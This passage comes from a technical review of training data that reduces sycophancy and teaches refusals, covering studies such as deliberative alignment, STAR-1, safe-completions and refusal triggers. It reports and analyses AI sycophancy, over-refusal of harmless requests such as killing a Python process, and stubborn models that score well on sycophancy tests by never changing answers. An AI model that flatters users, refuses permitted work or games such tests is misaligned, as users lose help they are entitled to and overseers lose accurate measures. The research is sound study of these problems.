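The 2023 recipe had the best scores and used about 1/85 as much computation as the Truth Serum. It also worked with a differently worded prompt, where its sycophancy score was 2%, whereas pinpoint tuning lowered accuracy by 12 points on that prompt. But Mytsyk and colleagues trained each version once and tested it on 100 questions, so the gap between 1% and 4% is three questions. The training and test questions also came from the same set, which makes this an easier test than the one Wei and colleagues used.

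The Truth Serum's results vary considerably between models. Under an ordinary prompt, the sycophancy scores of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B rose by 0.7 to 3 points. It is also unclear why the method worked on SmolLM3, because rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions, which does not directly affect the answer, reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward. The older recipe is the better choice for a developer who has an answer key. Without an answer key, the Truth Serum at best brings out what the model already believes, and if that belief is wrong, training will preserve the error.

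### Does such training make a model stubborn?

The main objection to all of these methods is that a model may become less sycophantic by becoming harder to correct. Users are often right, and they know things the model doesn't.

A little probability theory shows when a model should give way. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model and the user disagree. The model is right on such questions with probability *p* and the user with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. The chance that the model's answer is the correct one is then

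$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)r}$$

When the model and the user disagree, the model's answer is more likely to be right than wrong only if the model's reliability, *p*, is greater than the user's, *r*, and in that case the model should keep its answer. A model that is 70% reliable should keep its answer when it disagrees with a user who is right half the time, since that answer still has a 70% chance of being correct. If the user is right 80% of the time, that chance falls to 37%, and the model should change its answer.

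In Wei and colleagues' data, *r* is exactly one half, so the user is right only half the time, even though the user is a professor of linguistics and the prompt presents the claim as one about linguistics. A model could reasonably conclude that expertise doesn't make a user more likely to be right. The filter adds to the problem by removing the claims the model gets wrong, where listening to the user would help most. Ignoring the user works well on the remaining examples, but the model may also do it on questions it knows little about.

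The usual tests wouldn't reveal this. A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect sycophancy score in Mytsyk and colleagues' comparison. Two of their training runs produced models that gave the same answer to nearly everything, and the models' sycophancy scores improved. The researchers noticed the problem only because accuracy had fallen to about 50%. On a test of five-turn debates, they also counted a model as successful for as long as it repeated its first answer.

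Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) provide the most direct evidence for the objection in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They argue that giving in to a user is mostly an instance of a more general and useful behavior, revising an answer in light of new information. They gave four commercial models exam questions with a claim that a wrong option was correct, and varied the source of the claim. The models followed an expert or a reference work far more often than they followed the user. The models gave in to the user about equally often whether they were told that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, which counts against the idea that they were seeking approval.

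Shapira and colleagues then measured how often each model adopted an answer from the user and from a source described as reliable. On half of the questions, the model had started out wrong and the suggested answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 also adopted the source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 therefore looks much better than Sonnet 5 if only sycophancy is tested, even though it looks much less willing to learn.

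A comparison between models can mislead, because one model may simply hold its answers more firmly than another. Shapira and colleagues therefore also changed individual models in three ways:

- **Prompts.** They added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. The models became less willing to follow reliable sources too.
- **Steering.** In two small open models, they shifted the internal state away from sycophancy while the model was answering. Across the prompts and steering together, the fall in deference to the user and the fall in deference to reliable sources were closely correlated (r = 0.90). For the commercial models, which they changed only with prompts, the correlation was 0.87.
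- **Pruning.** In the same open models, they set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophantic replies, after protecting those that mattered for ordinary answers. General ability hardly changed, but the models accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, including correct ones.

These correlations show that the two kinds of deference fall together, but not whether they fall by the same amount. Some ways of reducing sycophancy may therefore weaken deference to reliable sources much less than others do. The pruning experiment gives a reason to expect at least some loss. When the researchers chose the weights again, using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source, about a third of the 1,000 were the same as before.

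None of the three interventions was fine-tuning, so the results do not establish that anti-sycophancy data makes a model stubborn. A prompt, a steering vector or a pruned weight affects every case in much the same way. Training examples can be more selective, pairing a bare assertion with one response and a sound correction with another. Shapira and colleagues expect that separating the two behaviours will take targeted training. But the user offers only opinions, not evidence, in both Wei and colleagues' template and Pandey's pairs, so a model trained on them gets no practice in telling a bare assertion from a sound correction.

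A developer could add that practice by writing each disagreement in two versions. In one, the model has correctly said that 17 × 6 is 102, the user insists on 112, and the target response keeps the answer. In the other, the model has said 112, the user points out that 17 × 5 is 85 and that another 17 makes 102, and the target response admits the mistake. The data would also need examples of users giving bad arguments for a wrong answer, or the model might learn to give in to anything that looks like an argument. The test should then report both the share of unsupported objections that the model resists and the share of sound corrections that it accepts.

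Labelling such examples requires a rule for when a model is wrong to give way to the user. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a response is sycophantic only if the user signals a view, the model moves towards it, and the answer becomes less sound as a result, for instance because it drops a needed correction. Changing an answer because of new evidence meets the first two conditions but not the third. When three people applied the rule to 48 examples, their agreement on the final label was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labellers should rarely disagree about arithmetic, but developers would have to expect a fair number of inconsistent labels for advice or feedback on someone's work.

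## How is data made that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests?

Deciding whether a model should refuse a request requires a policy, unlike checking a user's sum, which has a factual answer. The simplest method has no written policy, so the data reflects whatever the teacher model happens to decline. Later methods give the teacher a written policy, and some now judge the response rather than the request.

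### Pairing harmful prompts with refusals

In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning open models on instruction datasets that contained hardly any refusals. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, gave 50 malicious instructions to LLaMA-7B after it had been trained on Alpaca, and 44 of the responses were unsafe. They made refusal data in four steps:

1. Pick 2,000 questions at random from an Anthropic dataset in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers from a model.
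2. Have GPT-3.5-turbo turn each question into an instruction, so that a question about burgling a house becomes a request to write a guide to it.
3. Have GPT-3.5-turbo write a safe response, which was usually a refusal.
4. Review the responses by hand.

They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these records to 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples and fine-tuned three small models. Harmfulness, as scored by a model trained on human ratings, began to fall with only 100 refusal records and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the data. LLaMA-7B's scores on three general tests stayed within 0.6 points of the original.

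With 2,000 records, however, LLaMA-7B responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds. When Bianchi and colleagues skipped the second step and trained models on the original questions, those models complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions or on an even mix of the two.

The recipe also copies the teacher's judgement about what to refuse. In one published record, the assistant declines to compile a list of the worst insults, saying it avoids insulting language. Many people would consider that request harmless. Reviewers manually checked that responses were safe and appropriate, but they had no written rule that would have let them call this refusal a mistake.

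### What the base model already knows

A few hundred examples seem too few to teach a model what harm is. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested whether pretraining had already done most of that work. They removed the prompts from the training data altogether, a method they call response tuning. The loss is the same as in SFT, except that the model no longer sees the prompt *x*:

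$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The training data for the refusal experiment combined 1,000 responses from an ordinary instruction dataset with 100, 200 or 500 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' data. The model learns from this mixture what an assistant's responses look like, but never sees which prompt led to which response. At test time it receives prompts as usual.

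In the largest mixture, a third of the responses are refusals, so a model that had learned only how common refusals are would decline about a third of all requests, harmful or not. The trained models instead declined harmful requests at rates approaching those of models trained on complete prompt-response pairs, although they needed more refusals in their training data. They declined harmless requests that resembled harmful ones about as often as the models trained on pairs did. The same thing happened when the researchers put a few sample responses, including one refusal, into the prompt of a base model that had not been fine-tuned.

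This suggests that a pretrained model can already distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones, and that the training data mainly teaches it to decline the harmful ones. But the experiment didn't hide the prompts completely, because the refusals include explanations that can reveal the request. In one, the assistant says it can't provide information about breaking into someone's house. The test would be stricter with shorter refusals that never mention the subject.

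Even if the base model already has a general idea of harm, the developer's data still has to teach it which requests to refuse. A model can't learn from pretraining whether a particular company wants it to discuss car thieves' tactics, or in how much detail.

### Writing refusals from a policy

One way to set the boundary is to show the policy to the teacher while it writes the data, then leave it out when training the student. OpenAI introduced this method, deliberative alignment, with its o1 reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and here the chain of thought carries the policy into the training data. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the process as follows:

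1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Collect prompts labelled by safety category, and put the policy for the relevant category into the system prompt.
3. Have the model reason about the request with the policy in view and write a response.
4. Have a judge model that can also see the policy score the results, and discard the poor ones.
5. Delete the policy from each record, leaving the user's prompt, the reasoning and the response.
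6. Fine-tune the model on these records.
7. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that can see the policy.

If *P* is the policy, *x* the prompt, *c* the reasoning and *y* the response, steps 3 and 6 amount to

$$(c, y) \sim \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid P, x), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(c, y \mid x)$$

The teacher's output depends on the policy *P*, but the student has to reproduce it from *x* alone. It can do this well only by learning the policy and when it applies. Suppose a user asks for a text message that imitates a bank, to get a neighbour's password. The teacher might produce reasoning that the privacy policy prohibits helping anyone obtain another person's login details, that the user has stated this aim, and that advice on recognising such messages is allowed. The student trains on both this reasoning and the final refusal.

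In earlier methods, developers used the policy only to decide which responses were good. The model had to infer the rules from those judgments, which OpenAI considers inefficient and a cause of poorly placed boundaries between what the model answers and what it refuses. Developers could instead put the policy in the prompt with every request, but that makes each request longer and slower, and the model may overlook the relevant clause.

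OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests from users trying to get around its safeguards and at answering harmless ones. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, because GPT-4o doesn't reason before it answers. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, add example cases to the written rules, and report less harmful output and fewer refusals of harmless requests.

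A policy can also guide refusals that contain no reasoning. IBM's *Safety Refusal*, a guide to an open data-generation tool, starts with a policy file that lists what a reply must not and may contain. A small model writes new harmful prompts from a few samples, and software removes near-duplicates. A safety classifier then keeps only the prompts that clearly violate the policy. The small model writes a refusal for each, and the classifier checks that the refusal is safe. Because the first check is meant to exclude borderline prompts, the finished data contains many clear violations but doesn't show where the policy's limit lies.

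### STAR-1: from 41,000 records to 1,000

OpenAI didn't publish its policies or data. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) built an open version for small reasoning models. The researchers collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources, some written by people and others by models or from templates. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy, self-harm and misinformation, and the researchers wrote a policy for each category, drawing on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, was then given each instruction with its policy and wrote out its reasoning and an answer.

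GPT-4o scored every triplet from 1 to 10 on three criteria: whether the reasoning and answer were safe, whether they applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was sound and matched the answer. Only the 2,368 triplets (about 6%) that scored 10 on all three were kept.

The last cut was for variety. For each remaining example *x*, let p<sub>s</sub> be the share of the current dataset that comes from the same source and p<sub>c</sub> the share in the same category. The discard score is

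$$P_{\text{discard}}(x) = \begin{cases} p_s(x)\,p_c(x) & \text{if both shares are at least average} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Wang, Tu and colleagues scored each example by multiplying its source's share of the data by its category's share. An example whose source makes up 20% of the data and whose category makes up 30% scores 0.06. If either share is below average, the score is 0. They removed the example with the highest score, recalculated the scores, and repeated this until 1,000 examples were left. They call the score a probability, but the rule thins out examples that combine a common source with a common category.

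They trained five models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. They measured safety as the share of responses to harmful prompts that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labeled safe. Averaged over four tests, this share rose from 35.8% to 90.3% for the smallest model and from 68.4% to 96.1% for the largest. Scores on mathematics, coding and science tests fell by an average of 1.1 points.

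A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the 1,000 top-scoring examples reached 93.3%, compared with 83.9% when trained on 1,000 lower-scoring ones. It reached 70.6% when trained on all 40,000 examples of SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset that also contains reasoning but doesn't cite policies. SafeChain also differs from STAR-1 in its prompts and filtering, so the gap of nearly 23 points can't all be credited to the policies.

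Wang, Tu and colleagues tested what the reasoning contributed by deleting it from the records and training on the answers alone. They also used both versions of the data to train ordinary chat models, which answer without reasoning first.

| Safety rate | Before STAR-1 | Trained with reasoning | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| Reasoning model, Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
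| Reasoning model, Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Chat model, Qwen 1.5B | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Chat model, Qwen 7B | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Chat model, Llama 8B | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

Training on the reasoning helped models that reason and slightly hurt those that don't. Developers should therefore match the training records to the way the student model normally responds, even if that means removing the part that explains the policy.

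All four safety tests contain only harmful prompts, so they can't detect over-refusal. STAR-1 also contains only harmful instructions, and the models trained on it did over-refuse. When the researchers added 915 contrast examples, two of the models answered more of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones (78.1%, up from 68.9%), but their safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### The choice of teacher

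Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, compared seven teachers and six students using the larger set of 41,000 instructions. Bigger teachers wrote fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but their students weren't consistently safer, even though Llama Guard had filtered the data from every teacher. A developer therefore has to test the students rather than pick a teacher by its own safety score.

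Weak teachers damaged general ability far more. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest student, lost 48% to 57% of its performance on school mathematics and general exam questions after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters. The filter checked only for safety, so it let through reasoning that was safe but poor, and the student learned to reason poorly in general.

Training evidently made the students more likely to refuse without fully replacing their old behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, and many prompts that had at first drawn an unsafe response drew a safe one more than half the time. The unsafe responses tended to be those where the trained model's word probabilities had moved least from the original model's. Because responses to the same prompt vary, a test that samples only one per prompt will miss some of the harmful requests that a model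 sometimes fulfils.

### Judging the response instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to judge whether a request is acceptable, which is hard for dual-use questions, those with both legitimate and harmful applications. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model. The model fully answered one version of a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information. At least one of those responses must have been wrong, because the information was equally useful to someone with bad intentions.

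Their alternative is safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. It starts from the policy pipeline described above but changes the instruction to the teacher. Instead of deciding whether to comply or refuse, the teacher chooses among three kinds of response:

- **A direct answer**, if the request is harmless.
- **A safe completion**, if the subject is restricted but not forbidden. It gives general information and leaves out operational detail.
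- **A refusal with redirection**, if the model can't safely fulfil any part of the request. It briefly explains why and offers alternatives.

OpenAI also had to change its policy. Its earlier rule on illicit behaviour prohibited advice or instructions for wrongdoing, so the model refused anything that looked like a request for them. The new rule prohibits responses that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, so the model may now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods.

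The larger change is in reinforcement learning. Refusal training rewards a model for refusing when it should. Safe-completion training gives each response a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can get helpfulness points directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something useful. The table below gives invented scores for five possible responses to one dual-use question.

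| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

A serious violation earns nothing, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little. But as the last row shows, multiplying the two scores lets the model trade safety for helpfulness, while the aim Yuan and colleagues describe is to be as helpful as possible while strictly obeying the policy. A response with safety *s* beats a fully safe response with helpfulness *h* whenever its helpfulness is above *h*/*s*. At a safety score of 0.8, it wins if it is more than 25% more helpful. How much this matters depends on how harshly the safety model scores minor violations.

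Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use questions and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones, but it gave slightly more unsafe responses to malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues argue that these extra failures are probably minor, which is what one would expect from a reward that tolerates small violations.

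The helpfulness of safe responses to malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal a 1 and a response with some safety education a 2. The human ratings are better evidence. Three to five people compared responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote each response.

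| Human ratings | Refusal-trained version | Safe-completion version | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The safe-completion version also had a third fewer responses that raters considered clearly unsafe, and a grader that didn't see the policy rated its mistakes as milder. In a separate test on 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training. The two versions in the controlled pair were equally safe on those biology prompts, and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful.

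### The case for a plain refusal

Under OpenAI's safe-completion policy, the model should still decline politely if a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. A general overview may be harmless in itself, but giving one to someone who has just announced a plan to hurt people would still be a form of help.

Giving a safe partial answer is also harder than refusing, because the model must identify the dangerous details and keep them out of every sentence, not just recognise the request. A judge that filters the training data must be able to identify those details too. Yuan and colleagues consider their method especially well suited to stronger models, and call strict refusal an appropriate policy for early models that couldn't reason. Strict refusal may still be the better choice for someone training a small model.

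When a model acts for the user instead of just writing text, stopping may be the only safe response, but examples of completed tasks don't teach it to stop. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trained computer-using agents on three kinds of examples: ordinary tasks, harmless tasks in which the agent meets a risk and continues safely, and refusals. Agents trained on all three avoided 66.30% of the attacks in a safety test. Without the refusals, of which there were only 81, that figure fell to 13.00%, compared with 6.70% for ordinary tasks alone.

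Adding the examples of continuing safely to the ordinary tasks raised the share of computer tasks completed from 49.03% to 53.19%. Replacing those examples with more refusals didn't preserve the ability to complete tasks. The safety test may undervalue the examples because it counts any failed attack as avoided, even if the agent merely got stuck.

A developer can also change how a model refuses without changing which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by adjusting the model's internal state rather than its training data, so that refusals include an explanation and constructive alternatives. Training records could teach the same behavior, which would give the user more than an apology without requiring the model to decide how much of a dangerous answer is safe to give.

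### Templates for other languages

All of these datasets are mainly or entirely in English, and models that learn to refuse in English can refuse at different rates in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models on 200 harmful requests and their translations into dozens of languages. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of the English requests but with 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Testing only in English can therefore underestimate or overestimate how often a model complies with harmful requests in other languages.

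Translating an English dataset is the obvious remedy, but it keeps English names and concerns. A translated request won't mention a local extremist group or a slur that only speakers of that language would recognise. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore split each request into a frame and the words that make it harmful:

1. A model finds the harmful words in an English request and replaces them with labelled slots. The result might be "Explain how to make [substance] at home."
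2. The model translates this template and writes two paraphrases of it in the new language.
3. It fills the slots with harmful terms, with harmless ones, or with local references from a list compiled for that language.
4. A different model checks the template, the translation and the finished prompt.

The model should refuse when the slot contains "an illegal drug" and give a recipe when it contains "lemonade". The two prompts differ only in the words that determine which response is right. Some of the harmless versions need a more careful response that helps but leaves out certain details, much like a safe completion.

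The method turned 2,500 English requests into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. The researchers set aside 500 of the requests, and everything derived from them, for testing. They then trained several models, first with SFT on a mix of refusals, helpful answers and general instruction data, and then with DPO on pairs drawn from each model's own responses. The table shows results for three models that had already been instruction-tuned before this training. The first two columns of results come from tests in 60 languages, which used templates based on a different set of requests. OR-Bench is a separate test of over-refusal, and the last column shows results on a mathematics test.

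| Model and stage | Complied with harmful requests | Declined harmless versions | Declined OR-Bench prompts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 82.6% | 63.3% |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 13.4% | 27.4% | 50.3% |
| After SFT and DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 34.6% | 51.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| After SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 75.6% |
| After SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 49.8% | 76.2% |
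| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 84.0% |
| After SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 35.7% | 67.9% |
| After SFT and DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 24.8% | 68.5% |

SFT cut harmful compliance in all three models, and by almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in the others. It also made the models decline more of the harmless versions, with Olmo declining ten times as many. DPO reversed part of that increase for Olmo and most of it for Llama, and it left Apertus declining fewer harmless versions than before SFT. It had little effect on harmful compliance. All three models lost 7 to 16 points in mathematics, which Neuwinger and colleagues attribute partly to the quality of the general instruction data they mixed in.

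The two measures of over-refusal often give different results. After both stages, Llama declined about as many of the harmless template prompts as before, but five times as many OR-Bench prompts. Some of those refusals are correct, because a judge model classified around 20% of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful. The rest suggest that Llama learned to recognise harmless requests mainly when they resembled those in its training data.

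The harmless labels are also less reliable than the harmful ones. When people with safety expertise checked a sample in 11 languages, they agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They often rejected a harmless label because a toned-down or fictional version of a request still seemed harmful to them. Some refusals counted as errors may therefore be justified, and some training examples may teach a model to answer requests it should decline.

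## Why does refusal data make models decline harmless requests?

A refusal record pairs a whole prompt with a refusal, and nothing in it marks which words made the prompt harmful. A model may therefore learn to refuse other prompts that share only its harmless words. A stock opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" can make this worse by giving the model a single response to use for anything that sounds risky. Developers can add harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, or rewrite the refusals.

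### Harmless words in harmful prompts

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* proposes that over-refusal happens because training a model to refuse a harmful prompt can also make it more likely to refuse other prompts that share the harmless parts of its wording. The paper calls these harmless parts "refusal triggers". For example, a training prompt might ask for an explanation of how to break into a locked office filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents. Only the breaking in and the stealing make the prompt harmful, but the model can also become more likely to refuse other prompts that ask for an explanation or mention an office, a cabinet or documents.

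To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful prompt and write a sanitised version that kept all of them. The filing-cabinet prompt became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely. If GPT-4o refused the sanitised version, it had to write another.

The researchers trained models on harmful prompts x<sub>h</sub> with refusals y<sub>r</sub>, mixed with harmless prompts x<sub>b</sub> with helpful answers y<sub>a</sub>. The loss is

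$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

where ℓ is the SFT loss for one record and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the harmful data.

A simplified case shows why lowering α may not help. Imagine a model that decides whether to refuse by looking at a single phrase, which occurs in n<sub>h</sub> harmful and n<sub>b</sub> harmless training prompts. If it refuses with probability *q*, its loss is −αn<sub>h</sub> ln *q* − (1−α)n<sub>b</sub> ln(1−*q*), which is lowest at

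$$q = \frac{\alpha n_h}{\alpha n_h + (1-\alpha) n_b}$$

Suppose α is 0.2. If "filing cabinet" occurs in one harmful prompt and no harmless ones, *q* is 1, as it would be for any α above 0. Adding one harmless prompt about a filing cabinet lowers *q* to 0.2. For a common phrase such as "explain the steps", with 100 harmless uses and one harmful one, *q* is about 0.002. Harmless examples therefore lower *q* only for the wording they contain. Real models weigh many cues together, but the same logic applies to any combination of cues that the harmless data lacks.

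The researchers tested this on an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything. After safety training, they gave it the sanitised prompts and three sets of rewrites, each further from the originals than the last. In the loosest version, the filing-cabinet request is only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

| Share of prompts refused | Before training | Harmful data only (α = 1) | α = 0.2 |
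|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitised prompts | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Reworded, same content | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| Up to one detail dropped | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Several details dropped | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The model refused 71% of the sanitised prompts even with four-fifths of the weight on harmless data. These prompts are a hard test because each is a close copy of one that the model had learned to refuse. Refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the training prompts, as the mechanism predicts. The researchers also found a similar pattern in ordinary requests from Koala, a collection of user dialogues. In a safety-trained Llama 2, the requests that the model refused had internal representations closer to the triggers than the requests it answered. This correlation doesn't show which words caused the refusals.

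### Matching the harmless examples to the harmful ones

If missing wording is the problem, a developer can add that wording by using the sanitised prompts, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless half of the training data. The researchers compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca.

| Uncensored Llama 3 8B | Before safety training | With about 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
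|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Refused: database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refused: Koala | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Refused: harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Refused: hard OR-Bench prompts | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Complied: SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The matched examples led to far fewer refusals on every harmless test, but also to more compliance with harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, compliance rose from 1.36% to 7.95%, still far below the 85.71% before training.

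In the paper's results, matched examples prevented much of the increase in refusals that safety training would otherwise cause. The paper also claims that matched data reduced refusals to below their level before safety training, but its SFT results don't support this. Across two models and five tests of harmless requests, refusals were higher than before in nine of ten comparisons and equal in the tenth, where both rates were 0%. With two other training methods, refusals fell below the starting level in two of ten comparisons.

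The GSM8K result is also harder to explain than the paper suggests. The researchers point out that database commands use words such as "drop" and "inject", which sound dangerous in other contexts, but word problems for schoolchildren share little wording with harmful requests. Refusal triggers alone can therefore hardly account for a refusal rate of 96%. The same model refused no GSM8K problems when it was trained on the same generic data with reinforcement learning instead of SFT. In the SFT run, the model may have learned to refuse by default any prompt that did not look like the Alpaca data.

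Another comparison supports matching better because it changes only how closely the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones. The model refused 54.56% of the Koala requests after training on versions with up to one detail dropped, and 60.34% after training on versions with several dropped, which was slightly more than with the generic data. Most of the benefit disappeared after a change as small as deleting the word "legally". Compliance on SORRY-Bench also fell, to about 4%, so the looser examples made the model more cautious overall.

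Similar questions with opposite labels caused over-refusal in "I don't know" data, but here they reduce it. This is probably because the wording of the two filing-cabinet requests shows why only one deserves a refusal, whereas the wording of two similar questions doesn't show which one a model can answer.

Sanitised prompts don't correct another cue for refusal, which is alarming words. They keep the harmless words and remove the alarming ones, so the model never sees an alarming word in a harmless prompt. This may be why it still refused more than half of the prompts from OR-Bench and JailbreakBench, many of which sound dangerous. To learn that a request to kill a Python process is harmless, a model needs harmless examples that contain the word "kill".

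### Keeping the reason and dropping the refusal

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the responses but not the prompts. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. A larger Llama model first rewrote every safety response as one refusal sentence followed by at least two sentences of reasons. It then produced variants that omitted either the refusal or the reasons, or that named the requested act more or less precisely.

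The main test of over-refusal was XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that people wrote to resemble harmful ones. A typical example is a question about how to kill a Python process. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with shortened responses to a request about making counterfeit money.

| Safety responses in the training data | Answered: XSTest | Complied: AdvBench | Complied: MaliciousInstruct |
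|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and reason ("I'm sorry, I can't help with that. It is illegal…") | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal only ("I'm sorry, I can't help with that.") | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only, original wording | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Generic reason ("This kind of behaviour is illegal…") | 66% | 3% | 2% |
| Request-specific reason ("Counterfeiting money is illegal…") | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Dropping the refusal sentence raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 71%, and naming the harmful act raised it to 80%. The other three models answered 37% to 49% of the prompts with both the refusal sentence and the reason, and 65% to 75% with the reason alone. A response that contains only a reason still withholds what the user asked for. The model talks about the danger, the law or a safer alternative without saying that it declines.

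Removing the refusal sentence from the training data made some models slightly less safe. On MaliciousInstruct, compliance with harmful requests rose by six points for Mistral, four for Llama and one for Qwen, but did not rise for Gemma. Request-specific reasons brought compliance to between 5% and 8%. On four further tests, which include prompts that disguise a harmful request, Llama complied 20% of the time after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on both the reasons and the refusal sentence.

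Length doesn't explain the difference. When Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, making the responses about as long as the bare refusals, Llama still answered 74% of the XSTest prompts. The gap widened when the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048. With the larger set, Llama answered 16% of the prompts after training on bare refusals and 70% after training on reasons. A developer who needs many safety examples therefore has more to gain from replacing bare refusals with reasons.

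### Why a stock sentence does damage

Llama answered 39% of the XSTest prompts when the refusal sentence opened each safety response, 58% when it came in the middle and 60% when it came at the end. A model writes from left to right, so an opening refusal forces it to choose between refusing and helping before it has written anything about what the user wants.

Kim and Kim measured how firmly the models made this choice using the entropy of the first token, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. On XSTest prompts, Llama's average entropy was 0.25 after training on refusals with reasons and 0.84 after training on reasons alone. The difference was much smaller on ordinary requests, 0.62 against 0.76. Training with the stock sentence therefore made Llama's first token more predictable mainly on prompts that merely sounded harmful.

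The sentence doesn't have to express a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest prompts. The phrase opened all the safety responses in the training set and none of the others, so the model could use it as a signal for how to continue. When a user asked how to fix a cracked pipe, one trained model thanked them for asking and advised calling a plumber.

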